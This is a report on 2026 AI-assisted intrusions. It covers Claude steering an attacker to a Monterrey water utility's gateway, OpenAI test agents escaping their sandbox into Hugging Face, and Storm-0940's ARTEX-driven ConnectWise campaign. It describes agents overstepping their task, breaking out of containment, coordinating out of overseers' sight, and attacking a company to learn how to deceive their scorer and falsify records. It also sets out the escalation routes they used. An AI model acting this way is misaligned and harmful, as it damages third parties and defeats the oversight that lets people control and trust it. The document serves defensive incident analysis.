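A person could have learned what vNode is in a few minutes with a search engine, but only after suspecting that this page, out of everything on the network, was worth looking up. A model can apply the same knowledge to every item in the results using almost no compute. Dragos says that mapping and ranking a network by hand typically takes considerably longer, which is plausible, but this is an analyst's estimate, not a measured comparison.

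An intruder can know a product's purpose and default password from general knowledge, but also needs to know the password a particular utility has chosen and which machines it has connected. Claude tried to guess this information from details of the victim, and failed.

Booz Allen's test is useful here because the researchers gave the models only the boundaries of the network, with no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. One model noticed a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, and flagged it as critical to safety. The models achieved all eight goals Booz Allen had set, and one took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone. They mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. Default passwords failed in Monterrey, which may account for much of the difference in outcome,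 although the models in the laboratory were probably also more capable than those available in January.

### What the attacker knew and asked for

Dragos analysed more than 350 artifacts from the campaign, most of them malicious AI-written scripts. The largest was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which Claude wrote and kept revising as the attacker reported problems. Among other things, it could map networks, collect credentials, query Active Directory and extract data from databases. These are tools for office networks and cloud services, and they suit an attacker who wants government records.

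Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the attacker was trying to get as many government identities as possible and kept asking Claude where else to find them, which suggested that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. Dragos concluded that the attacker had not originally set out to target OT and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the attacker's instructions contained nothing specific to industrial control systems.

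Investigators had the attacker's instructions to the agent, so this is good evidence that the attacker did not tell it to look for the gateway. The evidence that the attacker had not researched the utility beforehand is weaker, because files from the attacker's servers cannot rule out research done elsewhere, and the attacker presumably knew that a water company would have pumps. Still, someone who had studied the plant and wanted to reach it would probably not have given up on the gateway after two rounds of password guesses.

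It is less clear who decided to attack the login page. Dragos writes that Claude identified and analysed the gateway independently. But SecurityWeek describes the password guessing as Claude's recommendation, which would mean the attacker had a chance to refuse. The safest reading is that the model chose the target and the method, and the attacker either approved them or let them go ahead.

The gateway in Monterrey was only a target. The attacker did not need it to control compromised machines because Claude had written separate command-and-control software, as agents have done in other campaigns. Within two days, that software developed from a basic web-based controller into what Dragos calls a production-grade system. In the Komari intrusion, by contrast, the administration software was itself the control channel.

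### Dragos's limits and later findings

Dragos said in May 2026 that the AI had relied on publicly known methods and familiar weaknesses and had introduced no new industrial techniques. It also said its investigations had found no attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt industrial infrastructure. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice to members of the water industry's threat-sharing body, likewise describes AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated".

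Dragos is more concerned about the number of potential attackers. Far more intruders understand office networks than understand operational technology (OT), and a model that identifies the gateway can lead some of them to equipment they would otherwise have missed. One unsuccessful attempt shows that this can happen, but not how often.

By August 2026, attackers were deliberately using AI against industrial controllers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers were searching for internet-exposed controllers and probing them with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies assessed this activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. Like Dragos, they describe attackers who drew on public information and known flaws, but they add that AI dramatically reduces the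 expertise and time needed to develop working attack tools for these systems. Jones's *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (2026) reports a similar result from tests, in which Claude could help attackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use. In Monterrey, by comparison, AI had helped an intruder find a gateway and guess at its password.

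Water utilities in the region have remained targets. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a campaign that affected a transport organisation, Mexican federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers used tools already present on the victims' systems. They also ran a chat interface for several AI models on their own server, which they left open to the internet. Unit 42 discusses Gambit's findings alongside this campaign but does not formally attribute both to the same people. It reports that the attackers stole data, including a copy of an Active Directory database, but does not report any attempt to attack industrial equipment.

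Dragos's statement about autonomous disruption was still consistent with the public record in October 2026. In the previous six months, attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security noted that nobody had publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

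## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face: the victim's own cluster, network and code tools

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target. Unlike the agent in Monterrey, which found a gateway but could not log in, these agents gained most of their access through Hugging Face's own administration software: the control plane of its computing clusters, its private network and an application that could change its source code.

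Three investigations cover the incident. OpenAI wrote a technical report from its own logs and the agents' records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack as the victim saw it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three researchers took no payment, but OpenAI decided which period and questions they could cover and could remove non-public information from their text.

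### A test that many agents could not pass

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

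The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another while looking for ways to cheat. Agents with more time were also more likely to join those discussions.

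The research model's training had rewarded it for looking beyond its task. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run and found that the model probed its surroundings more and more often as the run went on. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time of a social media post but had no function for doing so. It gained root privileges on the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI could look up what its training had reinforced, whereas Irregular could only infer why its office agents reacted to obstacles in a similar way.

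OpenAI also tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and surrounding software that its programming customers get, models attacked systems outside the test at less than one hundredth of the earlier rate. However, OpenAI was testing its own product on the benchmark where it already knew what could go wrong.

### Out of the test environment

The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. Many could install software through Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's research network that stores copies of public software packages. Artifactory is administration software too, because anyone who controls it can change what other machines install. OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory credential.

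In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the server. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used an unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's, and over the following week they ran their own code on the server. A security alert led OpenAI's staff to this activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The server failed under the load on 4 July. Responders then found that the agents had created an administrator account. The responders rebuilt the server and withdrew the shared credential. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating.

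By 8 July, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board on it. The next day they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without requiring a login, and it became their base outside OpenAI.

The agents' way into Hugging Face began with access tokens that other people had carelessly exposed. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working tokens of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. These tokens let agents upload datasets, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a server return some of its files, including service credentials. That afternoon, another malicious dataset made a server run an agent's commands, which gave the agents their foothold.

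Less than 13 hours later, by OpenAI's reckoning, the agents had gone from that one server process to administrator access across several clusters.

### The control plane and a shared account with too many rights

Hugging Face runs much of its site on Kubernetes, where each program runs inside an enclosure called a pod. The Kubernetes control plane assigns programs to machines and stores the passwords and keys the programs need. A program that processes datasets should have access to very little of this. It gets a service credential with a few permissions and normally cannot access the machine it runs on.

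Two weaknesses extended the agents' access. Programs in pods could obtain the credentials of the machine they ran on, which Hugging Face blocked across the cluster only after the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The cluster's permissions also allowed an account the agents could reach to create pods anywhere in the cluster, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). An agent created a pod with access to the whole disk of the machine it ran on, which gave the agent root privileges on that machine. The agents then spread to eleven machines and read keys from the control plane's store.

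One of the stored credentials belonged to a connector, a shared service account for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The tool saves engineers from needing a separate login for each cluster, so its account has to work in many clusters. The account didn't need full rights in any of them, but someone had mistakenly added it to the Kubernetes group whose members have unrestricted access. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agent held full administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

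OpenAI describes a slightly narrower result. With the connector's credential, the agents could see about 54 possible destinations. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster and used it to list the cluster's contents. In another, they created a pod with full access to the machine it ran on. In both accounts, the agents crossed from one cluster into others with a credential that worked as configured. noze concludes that this one line of configuration was more useful to the attackers at that moment than every unknown software flaw they had used. That seems right for the spread between clusters, although the agents would never have seen the credential without the flaws that got them in.

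Narrower permissions did stop one agent, which was running on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had obtained a machine's temporary credentials in the same way as the others. The credentials let it read information about that machine and the pod the agent had come from, but the control plane denied its requests for wider lists and for the stored keys.

The agents also took a signing key from the store. Services use such a key to issue identity tokens that other services accept, so anyone holding it can pose as a legitimate user without stealing a password. An agent used the key to forge a token and download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. trackr.live considers this the most important theft of the intrusion because the key, unlike stolen tokens, does not expire. Replacing every stolen token therefore achieves little until someone also replaces the key.

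A week later, agents reached the same kind of control plane at OpenAI, which had more reason than most companies to expect them. This suggests that Hugging Face was not unusually careless. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing material that earlier agents had left on the Artifactory server, and used it to make themselves administrators there again. Agents also broke out onto the underlying machine, became administrators of the Kubernetes cluster, and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI says that this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

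### The private network

Hugging Face's staff and automated systems connect through a mesh network made by the company Tailscale. An organisation can issue an enrolment key that lets a new machine join without a person at the keyboard. Hugging Face had a reusable key for the temporary machines that test its code. It was kept in a production store with 135 others, where the agents could read it.

The agents took the key on the evening of 11 July. They first enrolled a machine they had compromised inside Hugging Face, and a day later they enrolled their outside base at Modal, a computer that one of Modal's customers had rented. That computer was now part of Hugging Face's internal network, and the agents could use it to reach systems closed to the internet.

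Accounts conflict about how far this went. Tailscale writes that the agent enrolled 181 machines on the network. noze, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, writes that it reached 181 enrolled devices, which would mean that most of them were already on the network. OpenAI's list of key events includes only one enrolment from outside, which fits noze's version better but does not prove it. Reaching a device is also not the same as controlling it, and OpenAI's report describes no takeover of staff computers through the network.

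The agents found no flaw in Tailscale's product, but the company wrote that it should have been able to prevent the misuse and that the long-lived key did not need to exist. It recommends giving programs short-lived credentials, or passing their requests through a separate service that adds the credential so that the program never holds it. Although Tailscale sells such a service, the advice is sound, because an agent that breaks into a program can copy only what the program holds.

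### The application that could change source code

Companies often install an application on GitHub to do routine work on their code, such as testing proposed changes, updating files or commenting on problems. The application has its own identity and private key, and whoever installs it decides its permissions. Hugging Face's application could read the company's private repositories, write to them and propose changes. Its key was in the same Kubernetes store as the other credentials.

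The agents had this key for more than a day without getting the code, because Hugging Face also protected its repositories at the network level. Late on 12 July, they got past that protection by enrolling their outside base in the private network, and they listed every repository that the application could open. About two hours later they had downloaded private source code through the network. OpenAI counts four private repositories taken in all. The agents needed both the application's key and the network key, and Hugging Face kept both where one compromised program could lead to them.

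On 13 July the agents went on to change a private repository and open a draft proposal, which triggered the pipeline's automated tests. The tests ran code the agents had supplied, which only contacted an outside address. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release.

This was potentially the most dangerous access in the attack, since many developers install Hugging Face's software on their own machines. The agents' code had to pass human review before it could reach those users, but the pipeline ran it on the test machines before anyone had approved it. An application with read-only permission would still have exposed the source code, but the agents could not have used it to start that run.

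noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its automated workflows. That sits awkwardly beside OpenAI's description of a modified repository. The likeliest explanation is that the review describes what remained afterwards, as the agents' branch had been deleted by then. Hugging Face also checked its published packages and container images, and they matched the expected versions.

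### The scale of the attack and what the agents took

The agents' command and control ran over ordinary public web services, including datasets on Hugging Face's own site, and the agents could replace the channel whenever part of it failed. They used the company's administration software for its privileges and access to other systems, not for command and control.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the whole four-and-a-half-day campaign, which began on 9 July with the agents' work outside the company. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected the length of the part inside Hugging Face to about two and a half days. About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, the day the agents gained their foothold and reached the control plane.

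The victim's records made all this look like the work of one attacker, and Hugging Face refers to "the agent" in its timeline. Wijk and colleagues found roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents' records often run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so 17,600 actions, about 25 per attacking agent, can only be part of what they did.

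The agents also divided up the work. One would discover a way in, others would repeat it and post the results on a shared board, and coordinating agents handed out tasks. With such a board, no single agent needs to find the whole route from an exposed token to a control plane. But the agents also duplicated one another's work and had disputes over shared tools.

The attack slowed on 12 July. Early that day, a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators could not establish why these runs ended. The agents had also found little that helped with their test. Hugging Face's defences were apparently not the main reason the attack slowed.

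The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark, according to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The customer records they read contained only operational data about searches. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or hosted applications. noze adds that the agents read an internal database without changing it, and that network records rule out bulk copying from it.

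The company's own losses were heavier. Besides the source code, the agents took credentials for production databases, several cloud services and the staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. They also stored some of what they stole in two public repositories. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), a sponsored article, describes how a threat intelligence team found the repositories and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them, including stolen files with their contents largely intact. Anyone else who found the repositories in time could have taken the same files, so the small amount of customer data involved is partly due to what the agents happened to be looking for.

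### Missed alerts and an investigation by AI

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nothing raised the warnings to the right priority and nobody connected them in time. The agents' two busiest days were a Saturday and a Sunday.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, is more favourable to the company. It says that a language model sorts the company's security alerts, and that connecting several of them exposed the intrusion. Both versions can be true if the alerts were connected late. One of the fixes in the disclosure suggests they were, since it ensures that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

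Hugging Face then had to explain thousands of recorded actions, many of them encoded. It used AI agents to analyze the log, and they reconstructed the sequence of events and listed the credentials involved in hours instead of days. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. Without the decoding, Hugging Face might have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

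Safeguards on commercial models initially blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, because it involved submitting real attack material and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI had turned off comparable safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model of their own ready in advance, but did not argue against such safeguards.

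For a week, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert on OpenAI's systems led it to examine what its agents had been doing. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

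### Stolen answers or a hidden scorer

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions, and it describes the whole intrusion that way in the summary that Schneier quotes. It had good reason to think so, given which five datasets the agents had opened. OpenAI's report likewise describes agents that looked for the solutions online instead of doing the task.

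Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion about motive, and they had better evidence because they could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task, including the impossible ones. But the benchmark's paper had led them to expect that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness.

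The agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. They hoped that Hugging Face held records from other ExploitGym runs that would show this. Some also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed, but they spent days attacking Hugging Face to get around the check.

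The stolen datasets fit either explanation, since benchmark material could be useful both for its answers and for what it reveals about scoring. The 700 agents may also have had different motives. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn about the scorer, and that others were to find solutions to particular tasks and to get hold of shared infrastructure or credentials.

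METR's finding also has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Even so, the agents discussed the scorer extensively, and it is hard to see why agents that could already generate every flag would go to such lengths to get an answer key.

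### How the agents arrived at this victim

Either motive would have led the agents to Hugging Face by the same steps. Each agent needed information that its sandbox did not contain. AI researchers commonly publish benchmarks on Hugging Face, and a model can learn this from ordinary public text, just as Claude could work out what the gateway in Monterrey was for. Agents in several test runs inferred that the company might have what they needed. If the benchmark's creators had been known for keeping their files on a university server, the agents would presumably have tried the university.

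The smaller victims had even less to do with the test. The agents used the Modal customer's application because it required no login, and they used an account at a software storage company because the account owner's credentials had already leaked. Firms that ask who might want to attack them would probably not have considered either reason, or a benchmark's scoring rules, as grounds for an attack.

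The decision to attack was also spread across hundreds of agents. One found the exposed tokens and later the first way to extract files, and others continued the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that this was outside their task. They joined because the results would help the group and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

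The agents began using Hugging Face's administration software late in the attack. Their use of it was unplanned in the sense that OpenAI had not told them to look for a cluster connector, an enrolment key or a GitHub application, and these became useful only after the agents found them in Hugging Face's systems. The attack as a whole was not entirely unplanned, because OpenAI had ordered every agent to break into something. But OpenAI had named one program and one weakness, and warned the agents that any other approach would fail.

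An episode in May, two months earlier, came closer to that strongest sense. During a training exercise, an agent could not find a protein database file it needed. OpenAI reports that the agent reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, searched the site, and used a token that a user had exposed publicly to look for the file. The agent did no known damage, but it had already inferred a possible link to Hugging Face and used someone else's credential there, on a task unrelated to hacking.

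## The ConnectWise intrusions: a management vendor's credentials in customers' systems

In October 2026, intruders obtained service credentials belonging to ConnectWise, a company that sells administration software, and used them to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of hundreds of other organisations. Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, and says AI agents carried out much of it. ConnectWise's credentials linked companies that often had nothing in common except a backup product, whereas the service account with too many rights at Hugging Face had linked clusters within one company. There is good public evidence of what ConnectWise's credentials gave access to, but much less evidence of whether an AI agent worked out that they were worth using.

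### One credential, many customers

ConnectWise sells mainly to the outside providers that manage smaller firms' computers. More than 100,000 providers use its platform, and each may have dozens or hundreds of clients, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). ConnectWise acquired its Cloud Backup product when it bought SkyKick in 2024. Cloud Backup copies a client's email, files and Teams chats so that the provider can restore them after an accidental deletion or a ransomware attack.

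Each client has its own tenant, a separate area within Microsoft's shared cloud. An administrator of the tenant gives the backup service access by approving a list of permissions once. Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, then creates an identity for the service inside that tenant, and from then on the service can read and write data there with nobody signed in. It needs this kind of access because it has to run on nights and weekends.

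Every tenant has its own copy of the application's identity, but ConnectWise used the same credential to sign in to all of them. Anyone who copies that credential can enter any tenant that has approved the application, without first stealing anything from the customer. A second login factor does not prevent this. Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* that an application signs in without a user, device or prompt.

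The backup application had broad permissions because it had to read everything it protected and write it back when a customer needed it restored. According to an early Microsoft statement in Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk*, the application could also change the customer's directory.

Attackers exploited this kind of arrangement before they had AI agents. In 2021 the REvil ransomware gang broke into 60 direct customers of Kaseya, which makes RMM software, and through them reached around 1,500 other businesses, according to The Record. An intruder at a management vendor can reach this many businesses because the vendor has access to its customers' systems, whatever tools the intruder uses.

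### Two ways in

Microsoft says the wider campaign began in September 2026 at the earliest. It says Storm-0940 used ARTEX, a freely available program that directs AI agents through a break-in, against hundreds of organisations in industries from aerospace to law.

One method was to guess passwords. Between 10 and 14 October, the group's machines tried to log in to 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failures, about 460 per account, and no successes. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* adds that more than 111,000 of the failures came on 11 October, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, and that lockouts stopped almost 98% of the attempts. Guessing faster achieved little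 because a locked account rejects even the correct password.

The other method used ConnectWise's credential, so it required no password guessing. On 15 October, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, someone signed in with it as the Cloud Backup application to one tenant after another. Huntress noticed because the sign-ins came from an address at a commercial hosting company, whereas the real application connects from inside Microsoft's cloud. On the two previous days, someone using the same address had tried and failed to guess passwords at four law firms. Microsoft found that the attackers controlled the identities of several ConnectWise applications, and they once made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four application credentials.

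ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and published an advisory the next day. It shut off Cloud Backup at 05:00 UTC on 17 October, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. That was nearly 47 hours after the start of a sweep that took less than two and a half hours.

### How many tenants

Four figures for the number of tenants circulated within a week, and they measure different things.

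| Date of count | Counted by | Tenants | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Huntress | 162 | Confirmed unauthorised sign-ins |
| 17 October | Huntress | Almost 1,000 | Any sign-in activity from the attackers' address |
| 17 October | Huntress | More than 300 | Those of the almost 1,000 where a sign-in succeeded |
| 21 October | Microsoft | More than 2,250 | Attempted sign-ins |

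Huntress's figures come from successive stages of one investigation. The 162 tenants are presumably among the 300, so adding the figures would probably count tenants twice. Microsoft's figure is much larger because Microsoft can see its whole cloud, while Huntress sees only its customers. But Microsoft's figure includes failed attempts, and Microsoft has not said how many tenants the attackers got into. Huntress's figure of more than 300 is therefore the best public minimum.

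The larger number has often been misread as a count of tenants accessed. Microsoft, which produced the number, describes attempts in its post. The FBI issued a notice about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that, according to the notice, the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes the same notice as referring to attempted sign-ins.

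Help Net Security gives two conflicting origins for the activity behind Huntress's "almost 1,000" figure. It first attributes the activity to the attackers' address, then says it came from Microsoft's internal network and that Huntress had not tied it to the same operator. ITPro and Tom's Hardware both give the attackers' address. Help Net Security's caveat may belong to another Huntress finding, about changes to administrator roles.

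Reports of the attack's speed also seem to conflict. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying the group tried more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts a minute. At that rate, one pass through the tenants would have taken 47 seconds. But Huntress saw the sign-ins move from tenant to tenant a few seconds apart, which fits the average of one every 3.8 seconds for 2,250 tenants over the 141 minutes of the main sweep. The rate of 2,900 a minute exactly matches the peak of the password guessing and probably describes only that.

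None of the group's 151,000 password attempts succeeded, while the application credentials got the attackers into roughly three in ten of the tenants in Huntress's later count. One figure counts accounts and the other counts tenants, but the contrast is still stark. A sign-in with the application credentials would normally work at the first attempt if the tenant had approved the application, and repeated attempts would not have helped otherwise.

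### From a backup service to lasting control

A successful sign-in gave the attackers the application's permissions, but only until ConnectWise withdrew the credential. In some tenants they set up access that would last longer.

In one case Huntress described in detail, a ConnectWise application for managing Teams assigned itself the global administrator role, which has authority over the whole tenant, hours before the main sweep. Within about five minutes it had added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other applications that the customer trusted. One was a management tool used by the customer's service provider, and the other was Huntress's own security product. Huntress found and removed the credential on its product, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). Huntress later described two tenants where the attackers had followed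 the same procedure but added the credentials in slightly different places.

These steps give the intruder access that no longer depends on the vendor's credentials. ConnectWise could cancel its own credentials, but those the intruder planted belonged to other companies' applications and would have kept working. Any activity under them would also have looked like the normal work of a management tool or security product. ConnectWise could not look for them because it cannot see into its customers' tenants. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* argues that the main danger of such attacks, more than the agents' speed, is that a supplier can cut its connection and still be unable to prove that the intruder has gone.

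The attackers could do this only because the application had permission to change administrator roles. An application limited to backups would still have exposed a customer's mail and files, but it would not have given the attackers control of the tenant. In May, Microsoft (2026) described an unrelated intrusion in which a group called Storm-2949 tried to add credentials to an application and failed because the accounts it had taken over lacked the necessary permission.

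How often the attackers got this far is unclear. Microsoft said Storm-0940 gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations" but gave no number. It reported seeing reconnaissance, new application credentials and changes to accounts, groups and powerful roles in several tenants. TecnoAndroid's *ConnectWise Cloud Backup violato* reports that the security company Todyl examined nine tenants and found only sign-ins, with no new accounts or added permissions.

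Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles, mostly for managing email, in roughly 50 tenants. These events may have been routine automation, since their software signature matched the one that ConnectWise's own applications use. ConnectWise had not confirmed this when Huntress reported the events, and Huntress could not tell from the logs whether the applications were acting for ConnectWise or for someone using stolen credentials.

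It is also unclear what the attackers took. Huntress found no sign that anyone had opened email or files in the one tenant it examined closely. However, Microsoft does not log some of the ways applications read data, and Storm-0940's main purpose is data theft, so this is weak evidence that nothing was taken.

### What ARTEX does

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. It is a penetration-testing framework, a tool for checking an organisation's security by trying to break in with permission. A user states an objective in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents turns it into commands and runs them, from exploring the target to copying its data. ARTEX does not include a language model, so the user connects one from any supplier.

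The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX and found that these copies mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Those models are cheap and showed no observable guardrails when users presented the work as a penetration test. The model Storm-0940 used is not public.

The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, saying it was meant for authorised testing. The removal came a week before the sweep through ConnectWise's customers and made no visible difference, because copies were already circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet. Other attackers used the program against South Korean banks and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

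Amazon's decoy servers recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in the largest campaign, the agents searched for credentials to AI services, and the stolen credentials provided the computing needed to search for more. So attackers use ARTEX to collect service credentials, although in that case they had evidently set it up to do so.

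### Agents, a script and a list

Microsoft says that ARTEX sped up Storm-0940's scanning, password guessing and misuse of application identities, and that AI agents signed in to customers' tenants with the stolen credentials. Huntress, however, reported that the sign-ins went through tenants in a fixed, sorted order, which it took as a sign of a script working from a target list. It called the activity inside the two compromised tenants "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate".

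Both accounts can be right, because an agent can write a script or start one that somebody else wrote. Having a language model process each of 2,250 nearly identical sign-ins would be slow and wasteful. The steps inside the tenants varied so little that a script could have done those too. The small differences in where the attackers planted credentials might reflect an agent's choices, or just the applications each tenant had.

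Microsoft also describes ARTEX as needing little human interaction. This describes what the program can do, not how much people did in this campaign. Anthropic estimated how much of the work people did in the 2025 espionage campaign, and in the Monterrey case investigators could count the operator's instructions. The published accounts of Storm-0940 include neither the instructions to the agents nor the agents' reasoning.

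This makes it hard to tell whether the agents discovered the route through ConnectWise or the operators gave it to them. Some reports suggest the agents discovered it. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that the group used the AI tool to compromise ConnectWise itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) lists ConnectWise among the organisations where the group gained privileged access to cloud systems, often less than three hours after it began targeting them. The FBI says ARTEX can map which organisations trust one another and go through a weaker supplier to reach a better-protected target. An agent inside ConnectWise could have found the credentials and identified what they gave access to, much as Claude identified the gateway in Monterrey.

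But in the wording The Vanguard USA quotes, Microsoft says the group used ARTEX against customers after gaining access to ConnectWise, and does not say how the group gained that access. ConnectWise said on 19 October that it had not established how the credentials were exposed or whether a flaw in its product had contributed. An agent or a person may have stolen them, or the group may have got them from someone else.

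The group's history makes it more likely that people supplied the idea. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021 and habitually keeps its access to a victim's cloud by adding credentials to existing applications. Its operators would have understood the value of a vendor's application identity without an agent's help. A prepared list of tenants also fits this explanation, although an agent could have compiled one.

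Nobody has said where the list came from. With an up-to-date list of Cloud Backup customers, more than three in ten sign-ins would probably have worked, but some of the failures Huntress counted may have been unrelated to the application.

On 15 October, the attackers attempted a smaller wave of sign-ins from the same address, against 16 organisations concerned with public policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. Whoever chose the targets apparently picked them for the work they do, as an espionage group might, without checking whether they used ConnectWise products. Most did not, and the attempts failed because the application did not exist in their tenants.

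So the attackers seem to have done little targeted profiling, at least of those 16, and in that limited sense their use of the backup service was unplanned. There is no good evidence that the agents used it without being told to, and they were plainly under orders to attack. At Hugging Face, agents with a different task ended up using whatever administration software they found, whereas here the attackers appear to have planned from the start to use the vendor's applications.

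### Recovery and what remains unknown

ConnectWise disabled seven application identities on 17 October, revoked their certificates and invalidated the shared credentials. Access tokens that Microsoft's system had already issued could have kept working until they expired. The company also suspended two related products, for monitoring and user management. Cloud Backup made no scheduled backups for the next eleven days, and most customers could not restore anything, so the shutdown left them exposed to data loss from ordinary accidents.

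The service returned on 28 October. *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026), an interview with the company's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, reports that the outage affected more than 2,300 service providers. Raissipour said that ConnectWise had replaced all its service keys and application credentials, added monitoring, and reviewed its code without finding a vulnerability. It also extended two-factor login to its test accounts, a couple of which had lacked it. The missing two-factor login was a weakness, but it does not show how the credentials got out.

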